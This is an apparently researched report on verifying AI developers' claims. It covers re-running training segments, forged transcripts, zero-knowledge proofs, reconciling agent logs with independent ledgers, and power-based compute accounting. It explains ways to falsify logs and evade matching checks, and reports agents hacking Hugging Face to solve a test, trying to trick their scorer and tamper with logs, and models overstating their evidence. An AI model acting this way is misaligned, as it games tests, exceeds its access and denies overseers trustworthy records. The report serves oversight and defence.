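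Imamura recommends a neutral host, with no incentive to cheat either side, for a verifier that distrusts the developer. Cloud companies are natural candidates, because they restrict access to their data centres and often keep the locations secret. But some are also major investors in AI developers, which makes their neutrality less certain. The developer must also be able to trust the host, since someone who can defeat the hardware might be able to steal the model.

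Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. A forger might then have to defeat more than one design. But the model and the test questions would be on every machine, so a breach of any one machine could expose both.

A neutral host is practical for a safety test, which needs one copy of the model and relatively few chips. Moving a training run is much harder if the developer has built its own data centre. Someone would have to secure the machines where they are, with locked cabinets, seals that show tampering, and cameras or inspectors that the developer doesn't control. These measures would have to be in place before training began. If a run has already finished on unsecured machines, the verifier would have to test the record another way, such as by repeating part of the computation.

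## Re-running parts of a training run to test its record

Training is a computation, so someone else can repeat it on other chips. A verifier that starts from the same weights and uses the same data and settings should get almost the same result as the developer.

Repeating every training run in full would cost too much. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Verifiers can instead repeat small parts of a run, but they need a detailed record of the whole run.

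### The training transcript

At each step of training, a program runs the model on a batch of data and computes a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would improve the model's answers. The program then adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch.

The training transcript in Shavit's scheme contains what a verifier needs to repeat any stretch of these steps. In the version Choi and colleagues developed, the transcript lists the data in the order the program used them and includes the training code, the settings and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The settings include the random seed, a number that determines every choice the program makes "at random". The saved weights divide the run into segments.

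Suppose the invented developer saved the weights every ten minutes during its declared run, which used the whole cluster for about 26 days. This would divide the run into roughly 3,700 segments. At two terabytes per copy, the saved weights would fill more than seven petabytes. The developer could store them itself and send the verifier only commitments to them.

Shavit suggests that developers commit to the data and settings before training starts. At that point they don't know what weights the run will produce, so they can't work out a false list of data that would lead to them. They would then commit to each set of saved weights as the run proceeds. If they committed to everything only at the end, they could spend months preparing a false transcript.

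Re-running parts of a training run works badly for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks and much of the data is generated during training. Both 2023 papers leave this problem open. The gap is serious because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

### Repeating one segment

To check a segment, the verifier loads the weights saved at its start, W₀, runs the listed steps, and compares the resulting weights, Ŵ₁, with those the developer recorded at the end, W₁.

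The two will rarely be identical. Chips round off their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. These differences grow over many steps. Choi and colleagues therefore measure the gap between the two results relative to how far training moved the weights:

error = ‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

The double bars mean straight-line distance, calculated over all the weights at once. If both versions moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.1 units apart, the error is 1%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a set tolerance.

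According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the tolerance should be larger than the error in honest repeats but far smaller than the distance between separately trained models. The verifier will reject honest developers if the tolerance is too tight, and a dishonest developer can hide a change if it is too loose.

### How many segments to check

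Suppose a share f of the segments is false, and the verifier picks one at random. It misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. If it makes k independent picks, it misses them every time with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 59 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
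| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. In the example, re-running 59 ten-minute segments would take just under 10 hours on the developer's 10,000-chip cluster, or 1.6% of the declared run. A verifier with 100 of the same chips would need about 41 days.

Checking a sample of segments can easily miss a brief falsehood, just as checking a sample of agent sessions can miss rare violations. If exactly one of 1,000 segments is false, a verifier that picks segments at random without repeats must check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

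The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false segment it re-runs. If 5% of segments are false and the verifier recognises only half of those it re-runs, 59 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one, instead of 95%.

As with a sample of log entries, the verifier must choose the segments after the developer has committed to all of them. Otherwise the developer could record the chosen 59 honestly and falsify the rest. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) picks segments using a number that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The paper derives the same formula as the minimum detection rate for wholly invented segments, and the formula roughly matched the rates measured in its tests. The models tested had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters (weights).

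In this design, the developer commits after each pass through the data, learns which segments the verifier wants, and deletes the others. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But a developer that knew it had received the last request could falsify everything afterwards, so the verifier should not reveal the total number of checks.

### Forged transcripts

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed segment checks partly for settling ownership disputes, since a thief would lack the real trainer's transcript. The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random. If they came from an earlier model, the trainer must supply a valid transcript for that model too. The verifier then re-runs selected segments, favoring those in which the weights changed most.

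Other researchers soon showed that forgers could pass this check with less computing than honest training would take. Forgers could do this by exploiting the slack in the scheme's tolerances and the freedom it gave them to choose starting weights and training data.

Detecting a forged training record is harder for a regulator than for the judge of an ownership dispute. As Shavit notes, a developer hiding a violation can work from the true transcript, and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on training.

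Choi and colleagues left a forger far fewer choices by deriving the random seed from a hash of the whole data set. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in the data produces a new seed and an unrelated order, which would no longer fit the saved weights. The developer may add a short number of its own to the hash, so it can still run several experiments on the same data.

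Shavit also suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. The developer would have to commit to a transcript without knowing every test it would face.

### Traces of the claimed data

Repeating segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that a verifier could apply to all of them. It uses the fact that a model temporarily becomes better at predicting text it has just trained on. They measure this with a memorisation score:

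memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the claimed text

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer really used the claimed text in a segment, the loss on that text should drop sharply in the weights saved at the end of that segment.

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving the weights 18 times. They also examined published Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. On average, the score peaked where it should. The effect was stronger in larger models but faded towards the end of training.

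The test detected saved weights that had not come from training. It also detected a transcript that joined two different runs, because the later weights showed no memorization of the earlier data. In experiments with 20 random seeds, the researchers secretly left out part of the claimed data, and a test on 1% of the data could distinguish omissions as small as 5% from honest training.

Secretly added data is harder to detect with a memorisation test, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. When the researchers trained one segment on 5% extra data from another source, the memorisation test didn't detect the addition, but re-running the segment did. Choi and colleagues warn that neither method would detect modest additions to a few segments.

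The new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the training, not counting any repeated segments. The main results are graphs rather than an overall error rate, and the models were small even by 2023 standards.

### Checks from 2026

Later work shows that comparing weights can be unsafe when segments are long. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead. After repeating a segment, the verifier computes one gradient from its own final weights and another from the recorded ones, using the same batch. Honest repeats on different kinds of chip determine how much the two gradients may differ.

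The researchers tested this against a simulated cheat that knew the rule and tampered with training as far as the tolerance allowed. Its aim was to change the model's answers to 100 chosen inputs. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the results were:

| Check | Share of targeted changes that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Memorisation test alone | 86% |
| Distance between weights, one-step segments | 0% |
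| Distance between weights, 2,000-step segments | 100% |
| Gradient comparison, either length | 0% |

Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the tampering. In a separate experiment, all ten targeted changes to Qwen3-4B worked while its token-prediction accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The zeros apply only to segments that the verifier repeats. One setting that Su and colleagues recommend checks 25 of 500 segments and increases computation by 14.3%. If 25 of the 500 were false, that sample would include at least one of them about 73% of the time. The design makes up for the chance of missing false segments by requiring a deposit that a cheating provider would lose. A regulator could use fines in the same way.

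False alarms also accumulate as the verifier checks more segments. A tolerance chosen using one dataset wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest segments from another. If such errors were independent, checking 59 segments per run would wrongly flag nearly half of honest runs. The verifier should therefore set the tolerance for the specific run being checked, and treat a single failed segment as a reason to investigate further.

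Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, instead run the repeats on the developer's own machines during training. Their software fingerprints the weights at every step and repeats about 1% of steps, chosen at random. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, it lengthened training by at most 19% and caught nearly all changes to the data that were large enough to poison a model, including additions that the memorisation test missed.

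But the checking program runs on the developer's machine. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot forge, extract or alter that program, which is deliberately made hard to read. This assumption may be good enough for Liu and Sharma's academic leaderboard, but a regulator should not rely on it when checking a large AI company with skilled engineers and a strong incentive to tamper with the program.

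These experiments were all far smaller than a 10^25-operation run. Most of the Qwen3-4B tests, for example, trained only about 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters.

### Testing which model is answering

An accurate transcript can still describe the wrong model. The hypothetical developer could supply an accurate transcript of its first 0.9 × 10^25 operations, continue training, and offer customers the later version. So the verifier also has to confirm that the public service runs the weights at the end of the transcript.

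A verifier can test a service by recomputing some of its answers. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the highest total. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so both add the same numbers. If they also use the same model and settings, they should almost always pick the same token. In practice, more than 98% of tokens matched, and the rest differed because of rounding.

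For each mismatch, the verifier measures how far the provider's token fell short of the verifier's own choice, then averages over many tokens. With only 300 tokens of output, this method could tell almost perfectly when a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save money. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For example, a slight increase in the randomness of one model's answers was difficult to distinguish from noise when the honest comparison group mixed two kinds of chip.

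The check takes fairly little compute, because a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one. Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which detected the same compression from two tokens. However, these fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, so a provider could write the text by other means and then run the right model over it to produce valid fingerprints.

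Both methods need the reference weights, which a regulator might have to examine under tight security. Detection is harder for outsiders who see only the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that text-only tests were poor at detecting compressed models, and that a provider could weaken the tests by substituting another model for only some requests. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens revealed much more. The paper concluded that no software method worked reliably against a determined provider.

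Recomputing answers with a shared seed narrows that gap, but a provider that recognises test questions can still answer them with the right model. The verifier should instead sample from answers the service has already given and committed to. By the same sampling formula, if 5% of answers came from another model, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of those 95% of the time. The answers would need to be long enough for the verifier to recognise that a different model wrote them.

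Mismatches are common in the commercial market. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies whether one-word answers to trivial questions can identify a model, cites an earlier finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. Some may have altered the model to save money, but bugs can also cause mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed.

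### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Re-execution requires someone to load the developer's weights and data. Shavit proposes doing this on a small cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust, so that the verifier learns only whether the checks passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar proposal and claims that re-running parts of a training run on such a cluster could verify practically every property of the run.

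A zero-knowledge proof could avoid the need for such a place. This kind of proof is data that convinces the verifier that a statement about secret information is true, without revealing the information. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a model's weights and discloses the model's architecture, the test texts and a claimed result. The proof shows that the committed weights give that result on those texts, while keeping the weights and all intermediate calculations hidden.

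Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collected these timings, each for a single GPU, in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The tests differed too much for an exact comparison.

| What the proof shows | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A committed model processed a 2,048-token text correctly | 13 billion | Just under 15 minutes |
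| One fine-tuning step used the committed data and weights | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
| Committed weights give a claimed result on a 512-token text | 13 billion | About 2 minutes, covering only some operations |
| A committed model generated an answer | 31 billion | About 0.02 seconds per token |

The last figure would be a dramatic improvement, but it comes from a vendor's blog post without peer review.

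For training, the amount of computation needed is still the main obstacle. If the factor of 1,000 held for a full training run, proving the invented developer's 26-day run would occupy its cluster for about 70 years. Some researchers are more hopeful. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled their June 2026 paper *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

Proofs are more realistic for small fine-tuning jobs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes one that would fail if the developer swapped in forbidden data, skipped a step or changed a setting. It covers every step, so it would catch a single false step that a random sample of segments could miss.

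Safety evaluations that depend on human judgement are also hard to verify, because a mathematical proof can't by itself establish that a person considered an answer dangerous. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that, in a standard theoretical model, no zero-knowledge method works for every computation that consults an outside judge, but an efficient method exists if the judge signs each answer. An evaluator using human graders would therefore need their signatures on every verdict, and the verifier would still have to trust the graders.

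A valid proof also covers only the statement it proves. If the developer chose the requests for a safety test, it may have picked ones that the model handles well, so the verifier should choose them after the developer has committed to the weights. Even then, the developer could run the test several times and prove only the best score.

### Runs without a transcript

No method of re-execution can rule out undeclared training runs. The invented developer's transcript could be completely accurate, pass all 59 checks and lead to exactly the model that customers use. The verifier would then have good evidence that this model took 0.9 × 10^25 operations to train, but would know nothing more about the other 2.2 × 10^25 operations that the chips performed. If those went into a second model used only inside the company, the verifier would have no transcript to sample and no public answers to recompute.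 Shavit acknowledges that disclosing transcripts would not prove that a company had trained no other models, so a verifier looking for undeclared runs has to start from the chips and the electricity they use.

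## Comparing an AI agent's log with an independent record

A verifier usually can't repeat an AI agent's actions the way it can repeat part of a training run. If an agent emailed a customer in March, running it again would at best send another email, and the inbox and websites it worked from will have changed. The verifier needs a record of the original email from someone outside the developer's control who saw it go out. Reconciliation means comparing this independent record with the developer's log to find entries that appear in only one of them.

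### Matching the entries

One email in Zhao and colleagues' invented case is an example of a full match. The firm's agent needed a person's permission to send any attachment outside the firm, and three systems recorded the attachment in this email.

| Writer | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation server | 10:02:11 | A signed-in person approves permission g-5531 for one recipient and one attachment hash |
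| Agent | 10:02:14 | Email to that recipient, with that hash, under permission g-5531 |
| Mail gateway | 10:02:15 | Delivery to that recipient, with a matching hash that the gateway computed itself |

A verifier matches entries by identifier, content and time. Here the permission number links the agent's entry to the server's. The recipient and hash must also match, because a false entry can carry a genuine number, and the recorded time of the approval must be before that of the delivery. If two records share no identifier, the verifier can match them only by content and time, and may be unable to distinguish two identical emails sent a minute apart.

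If the gateway recorded an email that is missing from the agent's log, someone may have left it out. If an email appears only in the agent's log, someone may have invented the entry. If both records include the email but list different recipients, at least one entry is wrong. Financial auditors make a similar comparison when they trace confirmations from third parties into a company's books.

Matching can also fail because the log contains too little detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. If the database received 40 calls in the same minute, the verifier could not tell which one the entry describes.

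### Innocent mismatches

Clock drift can make a permitted email look like a violation. If the gateway's clock in the example ran five seconds slow, it would record the delivery at 10:02:10, one second before the approval.

Data also goes missing by accident. In February 2026, OpenAI lost some of the audit logs for its API platform, which other companies' software uses to access its models. During a migration, one service lacked a setting it needed to publish log events, and a separate fault had disrupted the monitoring. OpenAI discovered the gap only when a customer reported it. If a regulator had used those logs as the independent record for a customer's agent, the customer might have appeared to have invented the missing entries.

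Many organisations use shared accounts like the one that made it unclear who sent the firm's fourth email. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use. Others let agents use an employee's login. A newer kind of access token names the user and the agent in separate fields, so a mail gateway could record which of them sent a message.

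The pattern of mismatches can help separate accidents from concealment. A slow clock shifts every entry by about the same amount, and an outage removes harmless entries along with damaging ones. If the log is missing only the emails that the agent sent without permission, an outage probably didn't cause the gap.

### What readers notice in a false log

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a careful reader or an AI model could notice something wrong in a log without an independent record to check it against. It then tested reconciliation on the same kind of log.

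A harness is the software that runs an AI agent. It passes messages to and from the model, carries out the actions the model requests, and writes the log. An audit of the source code of 16 harnesses found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness itself. Thirteen kept no such record, and the other three kept only an append-only log that they wrote themselves. Language models read the code for the audit, and a model from another company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the last. The audit left out products whose source code is not public.

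Five of the harnesses then worked on 14 programming tasks, for at most seven minutes each. The model was Claude Sonnet 5 in 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in another 140, and GPT-5.5 in the 84 runs of the main reconciliation test.

In one experiment, the researchers modified a harness called aider to falsify its log while writing it. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a claim that every test had passed. The researchers had also added a hash chain to aider's log, and it verified on all 28 falsified logs.

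To test the readers, the researchers copied 115 genuine logs and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. They refined these alterations until a model that saw both versions side by side could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Each reader then judged a single version.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
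| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude was the best at telling false logs from honest ones, but its verdicts would be of little use to a regulator. If 10 logs in 1,000 were false, Claude would, at these rates, flag about 5 of them and about 50 honest ones. The people who judged the logs were volunteers whom the researchers knew, so professional auditors might do better.

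Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether aider's logs were faithful, it flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. It caught all 14 invented claims about the tests, perhaps because the log contained no output from such tests.

The model readers also overstated their evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark whether each answer rested on anything besides the agent's own words. Gemini marked 96% of its answers as having such support, but a mechanical check put the share at 41%. The figures for Claude were 87% and 69%. An automated compliance system that reads only the developer's log could make the same mistake and report the agent's claim as confirmed.

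### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues then kept a second record, which they call a ledger, in a separate process that the harness could not control. A harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so they recorded both. A proxy, a program that all the model traffic had to pass through, copied every request and reply. Other software logged each program that started and each file that changed. An ordinary script checked the harness's log and the ledger against each other.

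Before the GPT-5.5 runs began, the researchers fixed the matching rules and a list of exemptions for text that a harness itself legitimately writes. The script read each log without seeing the unaltered original. It flagged 64 of 66 alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 changed entries and all 19 invented entries. It raised no false alarms on the 84 clean logs.

The script could have raised no false alarms just because its rules were too loose. To test this, the researchers compared 199 clean logs with the ledger of a different run, and the script flagged all of them.

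In an earlier test on the DeepSeek runs, the script flagged 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions chosen beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. Adding exemptions after reading those logs reduced the false alarms to one. A regulator should therefore expect to need a trial period for each new log format before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

The comparison also uncovered a logging fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one action at a time. When GPT-5.5 requested several at once or added an unrecognised setting, SWE-agent rejected the request and prompted the model again, without logging the request or the rejection. As a result, 37 of the 412 actions the model requested were missing from the logs, and 19 of 28 runs had at least one gap.

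A safety investigator would want to know if an agent had tried to delete a backup, even if the software stopped it before it did any harm. Nobody was hiding such attempts, but the logs looked complete, so the investigator would have had no reason to ask about them.

### Misses and deliberate evasion

One of the two missed alterations changed a test result from "failed" to "passed" in the last output of a run. The run ended there, so the harness never sent that output to the model, and the ledger of model traffic had no copy of it.

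A harness could also give the same false result to both the model and the log. The researchers built one that replaced the output of a failed test with a passing result before either received it. Comparing the log's text with the model traffic would not have revealed the change, because the false result appeared in both. But the ledger had also recorded the test program's exit code, a number returned when a program finishes that shows whether it failed. Checking the exit codes revealed the substitution in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 runs where the harness reported results accurately.

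Finally, the researchers gave an AI model the matching rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. The script caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, because it checked only whether the ledger contained the text, not how many times. After a one-line repair, the stricter version of the script caught all 50 attempts in a new round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness. This suggests a regulator should have someone try to defeat its matching rules before relying on them.

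These were short programming tasks, and an agent that works for days across many companies' systems would be harder to follow. The ledger needed to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the logs, although the prototype stored 2.78 times as much. The proxy added only about a thousandth of a second to each model call.

The more important limitation is that the design depends on the honesty of whoever runs the ledger. The researchers ran it in the experiment, but an AI developer that ran its own ledger could rewrite it to match the log.

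### Who could keep the second record

Several outside organisations already see part of what an agent does.

| Possible writer | What its record could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every request that the agent's software sent to the model, and every reply | What the software did with the replies, and any use of another provider's model |
| Cloud host | Which machines ran, when, and how much data they sent | Usually the content of encrypted traffic |
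| Mail or payment gateway | The recipient and time of each email or payment | Actions that took another route |
| Customer or other organisation that the agent contacts | Requests that reached its own systems | Everything the agent did elsewhere |

The model provider has the most detailed record of what an agent decided to do. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in their GPT-5.5 runs, and each was identical to the copy in their ledger. For two harnesses they tested later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls. To use such copies, a regulator would have to specify what the provider must keep and for how long.

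A gateway's record covers less but is often closer to the harm. If a rule concerns payments, a bank's list of payments is better evidence than a transcript in which the model says it will make one. Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second record-keeper for each type of consequential action in every deployment and routinely comparing the records.

Like Traccia, commercial tracing products receive only what the developer's software sends them, so their records aren't independent even though another company stores the data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the mainstream products assume a cooperative operator.

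During a safety test, the verifier can keep the independent record itself. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a test environment that logs every tool call and takes snapshots before and after each run. The agent works with simulated services and can't alter the evidence. The verifier still needs another source for what the agent does in ordinary use.

### When the developer owns every record

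OpenAI's copies of the model calls are an independent record when a regulator investigates a small company whose agent runs on GPT-5.5, but not when it investigates OpenAI's own agents. A frontier developer may build and run the model, write the harness and own the machines. In that case, every existing record that a verifier could compare with the agent's log belongs to the company under investigation.

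The organisations that a developer's agents contact may have useful records, which can support the developer's account as well as contradict it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own models on 21 July, according to the AI Incident Database. OpenAI said the agents had been trying to solve a test rather than acting maliciously. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's own technical report supported this by showing that the agents had searched its datasets for answers.

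Independent records are useful only if somebody checks them. Services Australia did not notice OpenAI's agent in its Medicare portal for nearly three months, until OpenAI told it. Outsiders also have no record of an agent that works only on the developer's own systems, such as one that edits training code.

Investigators can visit the company instead. Three people from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's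 own technical report covers a longer period, including unexpected communication between agents in May. Investigators who rely on the developer's records need at least to be able to choose which dates they examine.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That may be worthwhile after a serious incident, but a regulator couldn't investigate every routine log this way.

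For routine checks of internal agents, someone would have to create a second record. An outside firm could run the proxy between the developer's agents and its models, using keys and storage that the developer can't access. The developer would reasonably worry about its trade secrets, so the equipment could stay in its building and send out only checkpoints, the signed hashes that would reveal later changes. Inspectors could then read the full text on site.

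A second copy of the agent running on other machines would not appear in this record or in an attested log. Only physical evidence, such as electricity use, might reveal it.

Even an honest developer has reason to want a record that its agents can't alter, because they might tamper with its logs. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, reports that the agents tried to trick the program that scored their test, in part by trying to tamper with logs.

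### Collusion and other routes

Even an outside firm may depend on the developer for much of its income, and might agree to delete an entry so that the two records match. To reduce this risk, the regulator could choose and pay the firm itself. Alternatively, it could compare the developer's log with records from several organisations with few ties to one another, so that the developer would have to persuade all those that recorded an event to delete their entries.

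A developer can achieve the same result without collusion if it sees the second record first, because it can copy any missing entries into its own log. The developer should therefore commit to its log before the comparison, and the verifier should collect the second record directly from its writer.

The verifier can also plant events to test whether the independent record is complete. If it has 50 emails sent through a gateway whose log randomly omits 5% of messages, there is a 92% chance that at least one will be missing from the log. Some of the planted emails should look like violations, because a colluding gateway operator might omit only those.

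An agent may also act through a route that the second writer does not monitor, such as a personal email account. Dai and colleagues prevented this by confining each GPT-5.5 run to a private network whose only exit was the logging proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

Most working agents need wider access than that, so a company might instead control their credentials. Otsuka and colleagues describe a "token vault", which holds the passwords and can make outside calls on the agent's behalf. The agent never has the password, so it can't log in to the service by another route. If the vault's operator is independent of the developer, its log can serve as the second record. A developer with its own password for the service could still bypass the vault, so the service should accept only the vault's password.

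### The cost to privacy

Keeping an independent record also creates a second copy of people's information. A complete ledger of model traffic contains everything an agent read, which might include medical letters or legal advice, and another organisation has to protect it.

Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields that the rule under test requires, and limiting who can see them and for how long. For the email policy, the gateway could record the sending program, the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash, without keeping the attachment itself. The approver's identity may also be sensitive. Zero-knowledge proofs can reveal one attribute of a credential while hiding the rest, so a system could in principle show that an authorised employee had approved an email without naming the employee.

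However, removing content makes mismatches harder to explain. Cline, one of the harnesses that Dai and colleagues tested, shortens long outputs to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model but keeps the full text in its log. A verifier with both texts can see that one is the beginning of the other, but the hashes alone would make them look like unrelated messages. As a compromise, a verifier can use hashes for routine matching and ask for the text only when an entry fails to match.

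## Comparing declared computing with power, network and chip data

A training run that doesn't appear in any log still needs chips and electricity. A verifier can therefore estimate how much computing a data centre did, subtract what the developer declared, and ask what the remaining computing was used for. This method, called compute accounting, suits AI because, as an article in Lawfare points out, large projects need thousands of specialised chips that use a lot of power, and the chips and their speed are easier to measure than data or algorithms.

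Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make compute accounting part of a wider scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The verifier confirms that the developer ran the work it declared, for example by repeating training segments, and that this work obeyed the rules. The verifier separately looks for undeclared work, which includes unexplained computing in known data centres and any computing in data centres that nobody declared.

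A developer can hide a violation by defeating just one of these checks, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole scheme as roughly as strong as its weakest check. A developer could also hide part of a violation in a known data centre and part elsewhere, so Baker and colleagues suggest that each search could use a lower limit, such as half the overall one.

### The gap in the running example

The invented developer's 10,000 chips could have performed 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at full speed. At 40% utilisation, they performed 3.1 × 10^25. Suppose the developer declares 0.9 × 10^25 for training and 0.8 × 10^25 for inference, a total of 1.7 × 10^25. The remaining 1.4 × 10^25 operations are unexplained, and they are enough to train a separate model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

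But the 40% utilisation figure came from the developer's own log. Suppose a verifier who doesn't trust the log can say only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%.

| True utilisation | Operations performed | Operations left unexplained | Enough for a separate model above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^25 | 0.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Borderline |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
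| 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

The finding is inconclusive. An independent measurement of 40%, accurate to within five percentage points, would be just enough to put the gap above the threshold. Even then, the missing operations might have gone into many small experiments.

The calculation is less favourable to the developer if it could have used the missing operations to continue training the declared model. Training that model has already taken 0.9 × 10^25 operations, so another 0.1 × 10^25 would take it to the threshold. Even at 30% utilisation, the gap is six times that amount. To rule this out by accounting alone, the verifier would have to show that utilisation was below about 23%, and the declared work already requires 22%. Few measurements are precise enough to separate the two figures, so an honest developer could rarely clear itself this way.

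Part of the gap may also come from different ways of counting. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. The chips perform these operations twice, but a calculation from the model's architecture usually counts them once. Full recalculation adds about a third to the total, so a developer that declares 0.9 × 10^25 operations could have run 1.2 × 10^25 on its chips. A declaration should therefore state which operations it includes.

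### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter may help narrow the range, but the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia's A100 chip. Most of the variation came from the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number and how it arranges them. The values of the numbers also mattered, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.

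A developer could run its declared work economically and spend the energy it saved on hidden work. The total would match that of an honest but less economical run. Kimpson and colleagues calculate β, the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading can't exclude, as a share of the machine's capacity. The energy limit on β is

h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE / (r_hidden × C).

Here h is the share of capacity the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔE is the uncertainty about non-computing energy use, and C is the machine's capacity in operations. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

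The next table gives the worst case over all values of h. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The last column applies the A100 results to the invented cluster, only as an illustration.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest β | Hidden work in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from repeating it, and the chip's clock speed | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
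| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as a measured part of a real language model | 0.071 | 0.55 × 10^25 |
| The chip was never in its lowest-power idle state | 0.059 | 0.46 × 10^25 |

The first figure is above 1 because hidden work in a smaller number format can run twice as fast as the declared work. These figures are upper limits that a real developer might not reach. But the researchers also ran a cheating schedule that hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity while using the same amount of energy as an honest run. The schedule's declared work used about 22% of capacity, the same share as in the running example. On the invented cluster, 41% of capacity would be 3.2 × 10^25 operations.

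The second row depends on an independent reading of the clock speed, which no verifier can currently obtain. Without it, repeating the declared work barely improves on the first row. Kimpson and colleagues also used the chip's own energy counter instead of an external meter. Their formula does not cover a whole data centre, where cooling and power conversion would add uncertainty. A verifier with only a power meter therefore probably could not tell whether the invented cluster ran at 30% or 40%.

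### Recognising training from changes in power

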